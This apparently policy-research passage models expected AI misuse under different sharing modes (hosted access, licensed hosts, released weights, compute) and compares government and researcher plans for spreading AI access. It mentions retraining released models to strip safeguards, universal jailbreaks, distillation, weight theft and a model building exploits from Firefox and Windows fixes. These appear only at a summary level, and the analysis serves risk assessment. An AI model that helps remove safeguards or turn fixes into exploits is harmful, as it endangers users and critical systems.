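Two papers make similar calculations in more detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage with an AI assistant and subtracts the damage that would happen without it. If attackers would succeed 10% of the time without the assistant and 12% with it, only the extra two percentage points count. The consortium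 uses u as a simpler way to leave out what people could already do.

| Mode | N | s | u | Direct misuse | Copying and theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | 50,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | – | 0.05 |
| Compute | 500 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.075 | – | 0.075 |
| Hosted access | 3,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Licensed hosts | 3,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Released weights | 50,000 | 1 | 1 | 50 | – | 50 |

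If the consortium shares only results, 50,000 people can read its reports and nobody can stop them from acting on what they read. But a typical report contains very little information on how to attack anything else, so u is only 0.001. The total is 0.05, or one harmful use every 20 years on average.

The 500 engineers who receive compute run open-weight models rather than the consortium's model, and private chips let them do somewhat more than they could before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) modelled a world in which people can use only the AI they train themselves, though it acknowledged that released weights give them another option. In that world, u for 500 engineers with a modest number of chips would be close to 0, whereas the consortium puts it at 0.3.

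With hosted access, 3,000 vetted users get the model's full capability, but safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, leaving 0.15 harmful uses. The consortium also estimates a 5% chance that somebody distils the model and publishes the copy. The copy would have no working safeguards and would give 50,000 people 0.6 of the model's capability, which would lead to 30 harmful uses. Five per cent of 30 is 1.5, so the expected total is 1.65 harmful uses.

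Licensed hosts serve the same 3,000 people, but the consortium sees less of what they do, and one attempt in five succeeds. The risk of copying is the same. There is also a 2% chance that somebody steals the weights and publishes them, which adds 2% of 50, or 1.0.

If the consortium releases the weights itself, 50,000 people with the necessary skill and hardware get full access to the model. The safeguards do not reduce s, because recipients can retrain the model to remove them. Tse and colleagues note that an attacker does not need to collect harmful examples for this retraining, since the model can write them on request.

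### What drives the totals

The consortium has little basis for its choice of m, but m does not affect the ranking. If one person in a hundred attempted misuse, every total would be ten times as high. This is useful because such numbers are hard to agree on. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind of ransomware attack for Murray and colleagues, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

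In reality, m would vary between modes. Vetting should lower it among hosted users, and people planning an attack will prefer a mode in which nobody monitors use. Both effects make release look worse compared with hosted access.

Copying accounts for nearly all of the total for hosted access. Halving s with better filters would reduce the total only from 1.65 to 1.575, while cutting the chance of a published copy from 5% to 1% would reduce it to 0.45. A consortium with these numbers should spend its next million dollars on detecting distillation.

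The average also combines two very different outcomes. In 95 years out of 100, hosted access would add about 0.15 harmful uses, and in the other five it would add about 30. A government that could cope with the first outcome but not the second should pay more attention to the 5% risk than to the average.

### What changes the order

The results-only mode has the lowest total because u is tiny, but a single hazardous result can raise u enough to change that. If one published finding gives readers a tenth of the model's capability, u is 0.1 and the total rises to 5, which is higher than the total for licensed hosts. Even a u of 0.034 would put the total above that of hosted access.

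A security fix can be a hazardous result of this kind. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). The researchers withheld those reports from the model, but it still built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. It finished the first within an hour, while users would have waited 18 days for the release containing that fix.

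The researchers tested that part of Firefox on its own, and attacking the whole browser would take more work. But they got similar results on Windows, where the model had no source code. The model used eight of 21 fixes to develop attacks that gave full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. A consortium that publishes fixes therefore cannot assume that keeping the details secret will keep u low.

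The modes differ less when a model of similar capability is already public. Suppose a free model offers nine-tenths of what the consortium's model can do, and every u that depends on the consortium's model falls to a tenth of its previous value. Releasing the weights then adds 5 harmful uses, licensed hosts add 0.31 and hosted access adds 0.165. The order is the same, but the difference between releasing the weights and hosted access shrinks from about 48 harmful uses to under 5. If the free model is as good in every respect, all three totals are 0.

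Something close to this has happened in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical biological knowledge relevant to misuse. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, so on that test the release added very little to what was already openly available. In hacking, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. A consortium whose model was no better than Mythos 5 would now have much less to lose by releasing it.

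Measuring u is harder than these examples suggest. Shen reported ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% on average for the top American models. If Kimi K3 were the best free model and the consortium's model scored 76.2%, the difference would be 44 points, or 58% of the consortium's score, which suggests a u of 0.58. But Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome on that test, so a consortium worried only about that outcome would set u at 1. The total for released weights is 29 if u is 0.58 and 50 if u is 1.

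Compute is an exception to the convergence. Free weights are more useful to someone with chips to run them, so for recipients who have no other way to get chips, better open models raise u. If u rose from 0.3 to 1, the total for compute would increase from 0.075 to 0.25.

Delaying a release can also reduce misuse. Suppose misuse occurs at a steady rate and a free model nine-tenths as good appears after six months, within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI estimated in July for hacking. Releasing at once would add 25 harmful uses in the first half of the year and 2.5 in the second. Hosting the model for six months and then releasing it would add about 0.8 and 2.5. The delay cuts the year's total from 27.5 to 3.3, provided the consortium reviews the decision when the free model arrives instead of releasing on a fixed date.

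Hosted access and licensed hosts could easily swap places in the ranking. A single licensed host that limited the model's output tightly enough to prevent distillation would have a total of 1.6, just below hosted access. With ten hosts, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%, and the total would be about 11. The number of hosts and their security therefore matter more than whether the consortium calls the arrangement hosted or licensed.

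### What the formula omits

The formula counts a defaced website and a hospital without power as one harmful use each. Fifty attacks that cost $100,000 each do $5 million of damage, and one successful attack on a power grid could easily do more. Murray and colleagues include damage per attack, which makes the result even less certain. A few enormous losses skewed their human experts' estimates of total risk so much that the average was higher than at least three-quarters of the estimates. The consortium's formula is cruder than both their model and Clymer and colleagues' calculation. Yet Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

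The comparison also leaves out defensive benefit. Releasing the weights instead of hosting the model adds about 48 harmful uses, but it also gives the model to 47,000 more people. If one in a thousand of them used it to prevent an attack of the same severity, the benefit would roughly cancel the harm. It is hard to say whether they would, because attackers can act before anyone installs a fix. Mozilla credits its improved bug-finding to both the models and its own better techniques for steering them, so a defender without a skilled team would probably get less from the same access.

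One person in a thousand may be a reasonable guess for the staff of banks and hospitals, but it makes no sense for a government that misuses the model as policy. If the government of a host country orders 100 of its hackers to use the model in attacks, m is 1. The government can also remove the safeguards, so s is close to 1. With u at 1, that makes 100 harmful uses, twice the total for released weights. A state with good hackers gains less from the model, but even a u of 0.2 would give 20 harmful uses.

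Published estimates are of little use for judging misuse by states. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Murray and colleagues include a top-tier espionage operation, but their estimates implied that the AI of October 2025 would reduce the expected harm from it. Those estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and the rationale in the models' output was that AI tools would hinder the operators. However, by October 2025 the GTG-1002 spies had used Claude against about thirty organisations.

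The formula also leaves out time. A host can fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model, but this protects people only if the host acts faster than the attackers. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that responded within one month would have acted in time. They considered projects that take an amateur weeks or months, and left faster threats as an open question. Xiao and colleagues measured the time to build exploits in hours, so being able to withdraw a model is less useful against hacking than against slower kinds of misuse.

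The consortium's calculation also treats each mode separately, but attackers can combine what different suppliers share. For example, GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox started from fixes Mozilla had published. They took only about $1,000 of compute, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). If a victim merely loaded a web page, the attacker could read files on the computer and steal saved passwords.

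Mozilla supplied the fixes, Z.AI the weights and somebody else the chips. Each might have judged its own contribution fairly harmless. A consortium that shares only fixes should therefore estimate u for a reader who has the best open-weight model and enough chips to run it. A consortium that releases weights should account for the fact that N can grow when others share compute. Lending chips to another 10,000 people who could not otherwise run the model would add 10 harmful uses that neither the supplier of the weights nor the supplier of the chips would have counted.

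## What governments' and UN bodies' plans assume

The consortium in the invented case could estimate misuse because it knew what recipients would get under each mode. Governments that announce plans to spread AI are often less specific. Some promise chips or open models, while others promise only "access" or "benefits", which could mean anything from a finished report to a copy of the weights.

### Ten plans compared

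In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations expert advisory body proposed that countries pool money, computing power and data for those with little of their own. Secretary-General António Guterres estimated the cost of the idea in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). In July 2026, delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

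China set out its offer in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) the same day. Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips.

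The European Union is building "AI Factories" around its public supercomputers and has started RAISE, a pilot scheme that pools computing power, data and expertise for scientists. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments endorsed a declaration that includes a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. In June, G7 leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use the American models that the US government had just closed to foreigners.

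| Plan | Mode it assumes | Who holds the weights | Who sees the use | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Is misuse mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body, 2024 | Compute and a repository of models | Users, for models they download | Operators of shared machines, in part | Compute only | Yes, in a chapter on risks |
| UN financing report, 2025 | Compute and released weights | Recipients | A cloud provider, in part, or nobody | Cloud time and later grants only | No |
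| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | None named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Only as risks in general |
| China's action plan, 2025 | Released weights, with some shared compute | Anyone, for released models | Operators of AI services | Not for released models | Yes, for AI services |
| WAICO, 2026 | None named, though it supports open source | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Only as safe and trustworthy AI |
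| American AI Exports Program | Compute and models, in a mix that each seller proposes | Depends on the package | Depends on who runs the data centre | Depends on the package | Through security measures and export controls |
| Pax Silica | None; it concerns supply chains | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mainly as a threat from rival states |
| EU AI Factories and RAISE | Compute | Users, for models they bring or train | The operator, in part | Yes, except for models already copied out | Little beyond screening of applicants |
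| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | None named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Only as secure and trustworthy AI |
| G7 trusted partners, 2026 | Probably hosted access | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Yes | Yes, as the reason for the restrictions |

None of the ten plans relies on sharing finished results, although this way of sharing had the lowest total in the invented case. Most of these governments want countries to build and adapt AI themselves, and Guterres warns that countries without the means risk becoming mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere.

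### The UN's fund for countries with little AI

The advisory body recommended a network of centres that would give researchers and social entrepreneurs expertise, training data and computing power, according to GZERO Media's summary. It also recommended a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have at least some ability to use and adapt AI. The fund would help pay for shared computing power and a repository of models and datasets. The advisory body designed the network and the fund to address a lack of resources, and discussed malicious use in a separate chapter.

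Guterres's report sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where electricity and internet connections are unreliable and few people have AI skills, to tier 4, where developers train their own large models. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would let the fund help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years.

Each country would get a minimum of computing power, data and skills, and the ability to reuse existing models. Guterres favours open-source and shared models that local developers can fine-tune, because new models are expensive to build and commercial ones often carry high licence fees. Developers would need released weights and enough computing power to run and alter them.

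Much of the computing power would come from the cloud at first, because that costs less to set up, and companies could donate cloud credits. But Guterres expects countries to move towards their own machines as they advance, which would make them more autonomous. If the fund succeeds, suppliers will lose the ability to withdraw recipients' compute as those countries move off the cloud.

If $1 billion were shared equally among the 92 countries the report counts as vulnerable, each would get about $11 million. With $1 million of that, a country could buy two of the latest eight-chip servers, assuming a price of $500,000 each, and each server could run Kimi K3. When Guterres published the report in July 2025, Kimi K3 was a year away and the best open-weight models were much weaker. The plan hasn't changed since then, but the same grant would now let a recipient do considerably more harm.

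The added risk is probably still small, because anyone who wants to use Kimi K3 can already pay Moonshot for hosted access. Most tier 0 countries also have few people who could run a hacking campaign. But 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, so they are unlikely to have many officials checking who logs in to a ministry's servers. A foreign criminal group might use a server like that.

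The report does not discuss misuse by recipients, but the fund would have people who could look for it. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and evaluators would measure changes in each country's AI capability and use. Guterres modeled the fund partly on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. The Global Fund pays out as recipients meet targets and has an independent inspector general.

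Those arrangements are good at catching wasted money. With little extra work, the panels could also ask the questions suggested earlier for public supercomputers, about models and altered weights. If a team lied, the fund could stop later payments, but it could not recover the weights.

### China's open-source offer

China's 2025 action plan calls for cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms for them and the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". "Open source" can cover code, datasets and documentation as well as weights, so the phrase does not commit any company to releasing its best model. But leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and the plan is most naturally read as offering released weights. It also encourages countries to share infrastructure and set up joint laboratories, which would add compute and expertise to what is shared.

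Unlike Guterres's report, the action plan mentions misuse directly. Its main safeguard is "traceability management systems for AI services", which would work for hosted access but not for downloaded weights, the plan's most distinctive offer. The plan's proposed safety guidelines for open-source communities could do more, provided developers follow them before they publish.

China's government did not define "non-sensitive", though the word could turn out to be the most important limit in the plan. The commerce ministry's draft list of export-controlled technologies may supply a definition. A future model on that list would presumably not count as non-sensitive.

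Chinese officials published a second plan in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) describes measures in eight areas, including more inclusive computing services and broader sharing of open-source AI. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) adds that countries should build international open-source communities together, in an open and well-governed ecosystem.

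The conference's closing statement focuses more on dangerous capabilities. According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the participants saw frontier AI as a potential threat to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. They called on leading companies to develop AI prudently, put guardrails on language models and deploy frontier models safely. They also wanted countries to act together against malicious use by terrorists and organised criminals.

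The same statement encourages open-source development "in a responsible manner" and asks governments to respect companies' own choices, but it does not explain what a responsible release would be. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 the day before the conference opened, and the model's guardrails did not stop it from attempting the attacks that British and American testers set. A company could therefore satisfy the statement by adding guardrails to a model and publishing the weights, without reducing misuse much. Guardrails alone would not satisfy a rule like Tse and colleagues', which judges a release by what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards.

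### WAICO's "technologies and services"

WAICO's mode of sharing is harder to identify. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. The ministry says WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. A summary by RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, gives increasing access to "AI technologies and services" as one of WAICO's objectives and supporting open source as one of its functions.

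According to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), WAICO would organise technical cooperation, staff training and joint research, and match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. A Chinese cloud company might meet a member's request with a hosted model, a chip supplier with hardware, and an open-source developer with a link to its weights.

The link would add very little risk, since every member can already download the model. WAICO would add more risk by supplying chips to run the weights and engineers who know how to retrain them. A member government that wanted to misuse a model would gain more from six months of expert help than from another open release.

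Sun and Zhou also report that WAICO membership will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development or stop it from working with outsiders. This makes WAICO easy to join, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counted 38 founding members by November. But an organisation that promises to avoid constraints would struggle to run the inspections that Belfield wanted for licensed hosts.

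WAICO still has time to settle such questions. China's legislature approved the agreement establishing it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first founding member to approve the agreement, and preparations for full operation were still under way. Members could agree that WAICO will ask for safeguards whenever it arranges hosted access or compute, but not when it supports open-source cooperation.

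### American packages

Under Trump's order, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages for export. A package combines chips and data centre equipment, cloud services, systems for handling data, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. The order is meant to spread American technology and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

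The order requires each proposal to state who will build, own and operate the data centres. These details are a better guide to the risk of misuse than the list of equipment. If an American company runs a data centre in Nairobi, it can check its customers and close their accounts. If a Kenyan ministry owns and runs the same machines, it can install any open-weight model, and the seller may never know. If the ministry also receives a closed model to run on those machines, it becomes a licensed host.

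A buyer should ask about each part of a package separately, since a dispute would affect them differently. The directive of June 2026 cut off two hosted models within hours, but it could not have stopped customers from running other models on chips they already owned. A ministry that bought a package mainly for its hosted model could be left with expensive hardware and nothing from the original supplier to run on it.

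The order's protections against misuse focus mainly on security and on keeping technology from forbidden buyers. Protection against misuse by an approved buyer depends on the contract. The Commerce Department could require every package to specify who keeps logs, who can suspend a user and what happens to the weights when the contract ends. It already has to review the proposals, so this would add little work.

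Pax Silica is easier to misread because it comes up in many discussions of allied access to AI. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and India joined in February 2026. Members cooperate on the supply chain, including minerals, energy and chips, and on protecting sensitive technology from countries they distrust.

Pax Silica members cooperate on the supply chain, but this does not entitle them to the finished models. The June directive applied to every foreign national, so Japanese and British users lost Fable 5 too. A government that joined to secure access to frontier models would need a separate agreement that covers them.

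### European supercomputers

The European plans assume that countries will share AI by giving access to compute. Researchers and start-ups apply for time on a public machine and usually bring a model or train one there, so screening the applicants and their projects matters more than monitoring the machines.

Retraining an open model could look insignificant in such a scheme. The two-hour retraining of Kimi K3 described earlier used 128 chip-hours, less than one chip can provide in a week.

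The EU also plans much larger sites, called AI Gigafactories, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. At the per-chip speed assumed earlier, one site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A consortium of universities given a whole site for a few weeks could train a model at a scale that usually only the largest developers can afford.

Such a project would start with shared compute and end with a new set of weights. The partners might then host the model, give each country a copy or publish it, and that choice would affect how exposed the model is far more than the decision to share chips. They would face pressure to publish because taxpayers had paid for the work and scientists would want to check it. The partners should agree on who will control the weights before training starts, because there is no finished model to argue over at that point.

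### Promises of access and benefits

Nearly 90 countries and international organisations supported the New Delhi declaration. Its voluntary charter promotes access to the basic resources needed for AI, but leaves each country to decide what to provide. A government could honour the charter by donating chips, paying for hosted accounts or publishing a dataset.

AI companies made separate voluntary commitments at the summit to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Neither commitment guarantees anyone access to a model. A developer has detailed statistics only for models that it or a partner hosts, so the first commitment assumes hosted access, although the companies did not present it as a choice about how to share models.

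The Global Dialogue in Geneva produced similar language. In an abstract of the co-chairs' summary, the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports agreement that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone". The co-chairs also considered "access to relevant technologies and resources" essential. "Capacity" suggests something a country keeps, such as trained staff or its own machines, so hosted access alone looks insufficient. But the abstract does not mention who should hold a model's weights.

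Some participants wanted independence more explicitly. South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for "benefit-sharing among all stakeholders" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that these countries risk lasting dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own data. A supplier could share benefits by sending vaccines or crop forecasts, which would expose very little dangerous capability but would not reduce this dependence. A supplier who sent model weights to try to reduce it would give up control over misuse.

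The vagueness makes agreement easier, because governments that would never agree on who may hold a frontier model can still agree that poor countries need more computing power and skills. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

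If a plan promises "access" without saying what kind, the official who has the budget for it will probably buy whatever is easiest to obtain, and may not consult anyone who has thought about misuse. The next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, would be a good occasion to ask donors to specify which way of sharing AI they are paying for.

### The G7's trusted partners

The G7 summit in Evian, France, opened on 15 June 2026, three days after the United States told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Newsday reported that the dispute had fed European distrust of American dominance in technology. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, French officials worried about attacks using such models and about allies losing tools that could protect their energy, water and health networks.

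G7 leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models, which would exempt those partners from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) attributed this to three diplomatic sources. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reports that the conversations were mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, around the opening dinner. The partners could have been countries or companies.

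President Emmanuel Macron discussed the idea with other leaders and with technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) described the talks as exploring how to deploy the most advanced models through trusted partners. Deploying through partners differs from giving them access as customers, because a partner that deploys a model for others might run it on its own machines.

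In the simplest reading, 3,000 vetted people in the six other G7 countries use a model that the developer hosts. With the invented figures from the consortium's case, the expected total is 1.65 harmful uses a year, as before.

If each of the six governments instead hosts its own copy for the same 3,000 people, the developer can no longer monitor much of the use, and thieves have six targets. If each host has a 2% chance of theft in a year, the chance that somebody steals at least one copy that year is about 11%. Theft then accounts for 5.7 harmful uses, copying through the model's answers for 1.5 and direct misuse for 0.6, for a total of 7.8.

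The definition of "partner" could matter even more. If Washington approved whole countries and the developer let 300,000 of their residents use its hosted model, direct misuse would account for 15 harmful uses. Adding the same 1.5 for copying gives 16.5, twice the total for the six government hosts. That total is probably too low, because more accounts would make copying easier to hide. A tightly limited group of licensed hosts could therefore allow less misuse than a hosted service open to everyone in a friendly country.

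Identity checks would also differ between these readings. A developer can check a power company's staff individually, but for a whole country it would have to rely on citizenship or location. Citizenship doesn't show what someone plans to do. The ban on foreigners had the same weakness, and an exemption based on nationality would have kept it.

The summit ended on 17 June without settling any of this, and the trusted-partner scheme was still under discussion. In a joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The G7 Research Group wrote that Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks, and noted reports of an American-led coalition built around a trusted-partner programme.

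The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appeared to support fairer access, which Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) suggests other governments would have welcomed. But the companies could not exempt anyone from an American government order. It was also unclear which countries the circle of trust would include. Brookings points out that France had involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions, and a scheme limited to the G7 would have excluded all five.

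The US government did not then follow the proposal. Lutnick gave the first exemptions to US organisations, and he lifted the remaining controls at the end of June. That ended the ban from which the partners had wanted an exemption, and removed the most urgent reason to agree on who the partners were.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, later got access to Mythos 5 through Anthropic's own vetting. This resembles the narrowest reading of "trusted partner", since one known institution uses a model for an agreed purpose. But it doesn't protect ENISA against another order from Washington like the one that led to the idea being raised at Evian.

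## What researchers' proposals assume

Researchers have also proposed ways to give countries without a frontier developer more dependable access than ENISA's. They disagree most about whether such a country needs to own a share of a frontier model or only needs a firm guarantee that it can use one. Many of their proposals focus on who should benefit and don't specify how the AI would be shared.

### GovAI's three options

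Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sorted the options by what a country or company shares, which can be the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns.

Resources include computing power, data, skilled people and information about training methods. They let recipients build systems for their own languages and needs, but could also help malicious recipients build harmful ones. A country that gets chips but has no engineers may gain little. Moving scarce chips away from the leading developers could delay advances that would benefit everyone.

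Access can mean an app, an API or open weights. The main risk is misuse, so Dennis and colleagues suggest structured access, at least at first. They also consider subsidies and lower prices for poorer places, because a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year in January 2025, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

GovAI's classification counts both an API and open weights as "access", which is too broad a category for judging misuse. In the consortium's hypothetical case, hosted access added 1.65 expected harmful uses a year, while released weights added 50. A donor who follows the classification still has to decide who will hold the weights.

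Governments could share money with other countries by taxing AI profits and spending more on foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. In a summary of their report, Dennis and colleagues judge that sharing money gives recipients the most flexibility but is hard to arrange. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid.

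Recipients of money can use it to buy model capability. At the prices used earlier, $1 million buys two eight-chip servers that can each run Kimi K3, or about 67 billion tokens of output from Moonshot's hosted version. Money alone is not enough to get Mythos 5, because Anthropic also checks who wants the model. The added risk therefore comes mainly from governments or organised groups that want private machines and could not otherwise afford them. If the same $1 million is divided among 10,000 households, each gets $100, which is very little help in planning a cyberattack.

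Dennis and colleagues sensibly advise starting with digital infrastructure and development applications, because about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access and most other modes of sharing depend on it. But their advice leaves the choice between modes to later international talks, and a country with good connections and trained staff will soon want a strong model.

### Hosted access on negotiated terms

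In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers, meaning fairly strong countries without a frontier developer, should stop trying to build frontier AI and import it instead. Ordinary API accounts are too unreliable for this because young companies keep changing their prices, models and terms, so Leicht wants governments to sign framework agreements with major developers. Each agreement would supply the government directly and set guarantees for the contracts that the country's private companies sign later.

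Leicht plans for different levels of trouble with a supplier. If a supplier raises its prices or offers a weaker model, a buyer can switch, provided its software works with several developers' models. If a supplier runs short of computing power and serves its own country first, a buyer is safer with data centres run by different companies in different places.

At the third level, the exporter cuts a country off completely. Leicht considers this a last resort that would ruin the exporter's reputation. To guard against this, an importing government could run its most sensitive work in secure domestic data centres and keep a weaker model in reserve from a developer in an allied country, such as France's Mistral. The developer would usually hold the weights, but the secure data centres could need something like a licensed host.

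The June 2026 shutdown suggests that the possibility of a complete cut-off deserves more weight, because the US government imposed the shutdown on close allies with which it had no dispute.

All three levels concern harm to the buyer, so negotiators would have to add terms on misuse by the buyer's own officials and residents. An agreement that opened a model to a whole economy would resemble the widest reading of the G7's "trusted partners", under which most of the expected harm came from direct misuse.

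A supplier can reduce this risk by selling a narrower product. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, recommended that the US government support applications built on AI, partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing power of their own. An application that checks tax returns, for example, exposes far less than a general model, but it would not satisfy a government that wants the best AI for its defence.

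### Access in exchange for safety commitments

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States let allied states use its private frontier models under monitoring, in exchange for those states taking steps within their own borders to stop weaponised AI from spreading. The supplier could offer a model one to three generations old, restrict it to one field, filter its answers or limit how many copies run at once. If the supplier kept the weights, it could also end access at any time.

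This proposal treats misuse carefully, but better open-weight models have reduced the value of what the United States can offer. A partner has little reason to accept monitoring and new laws in exchange for a year-old closed model when the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. The newest models would still be valuable, particularly for defence against hacking, but the United States would be most reluctant to share them.

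*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power much as it was, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. A state that gave up its own AI programme in exchange for benefits would have to trust that they would continue, because it would have little left to bargain with if they stopped. It might therefore demand a share of power, such as a formal say in how the United States uses its most advanced models.

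In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an alliance whose members would regulate dangerous frontier models at home, share the benefits of safe ones, and use export controls and security rules to keep risky models away from non-members. The United States and its allies would lead because they dominate the supply chain for AI chips. An international body would set standards and could inspect members. A member that broke the rules would risk losing access to frontier hardware and software.

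O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" uses chips mainly as a means of enforcement. Recipients could choose among cash, training, subsidised use of deployed models, help adapting those models, and computing capacity reserved for running them. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep any compute and weights it had received. This risk is a reason to prefer hosted models and rented compute, which the alliance could withdraw.

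The threat of expulsion is weaker now than in 2024, because an expelled state would lose future deliveries but could still run Kimi K3.1 Pro on chips it already owned. O'Keefe also left open whether membership should be limited to democracies. An alliance without China could not stop Chinese developers from publishing weights, so outsiders could download much of what members had agreed to restrict.

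*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty that would limit the compute used to train AI, devotes one sentence to sharing. It says states would work in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. This is vague enough that a government could cite it in support of anything from free vaccines to a copy of the model weights.

### Joint laboratories

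*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop frontier models and distribute them. It could buy access from existing developers on behalf of poorer countries, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts. Or it could build models and offer them to states that accept safety rules, in which case it would hold the weights itself.

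The paper recommends restrictions on moving the weights and considers excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. It also notes that a model good enough to protect critical infrastructure would be exceptionally dangerous if misused. Project Glasswing now does some of that protective work, and a private company chooses its members. A Collaborative would give governments more say over membership, but sharing the model would be just as dangerous.

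The paper also proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN. Researchers would study how to make AI reliable and harder to misuse, working with models that developers agreed to let them use. The project would publish its safety findings, and members could own other valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply. Members would therefore mainly receive research results. The project could fail if developers refused to give its researchers enough access to their models.

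*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint laboratory that would itself develop powerful AI. Its first products would probably be scientific breakthroughs that extend AlphaFold's achievements, and the laboratory would release them only after verifying that they posed no safety risk. This is close to sharing only results, an approach that none of the ten official plans relies on.

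MAGIC's member states might have to trust the laboratory without seeing its internal research. The proposal assumes they would join anyway for the economic benefits and greater safety. It also says that members might deploy later systems themselves. They would then have to agree on who holds the weights.

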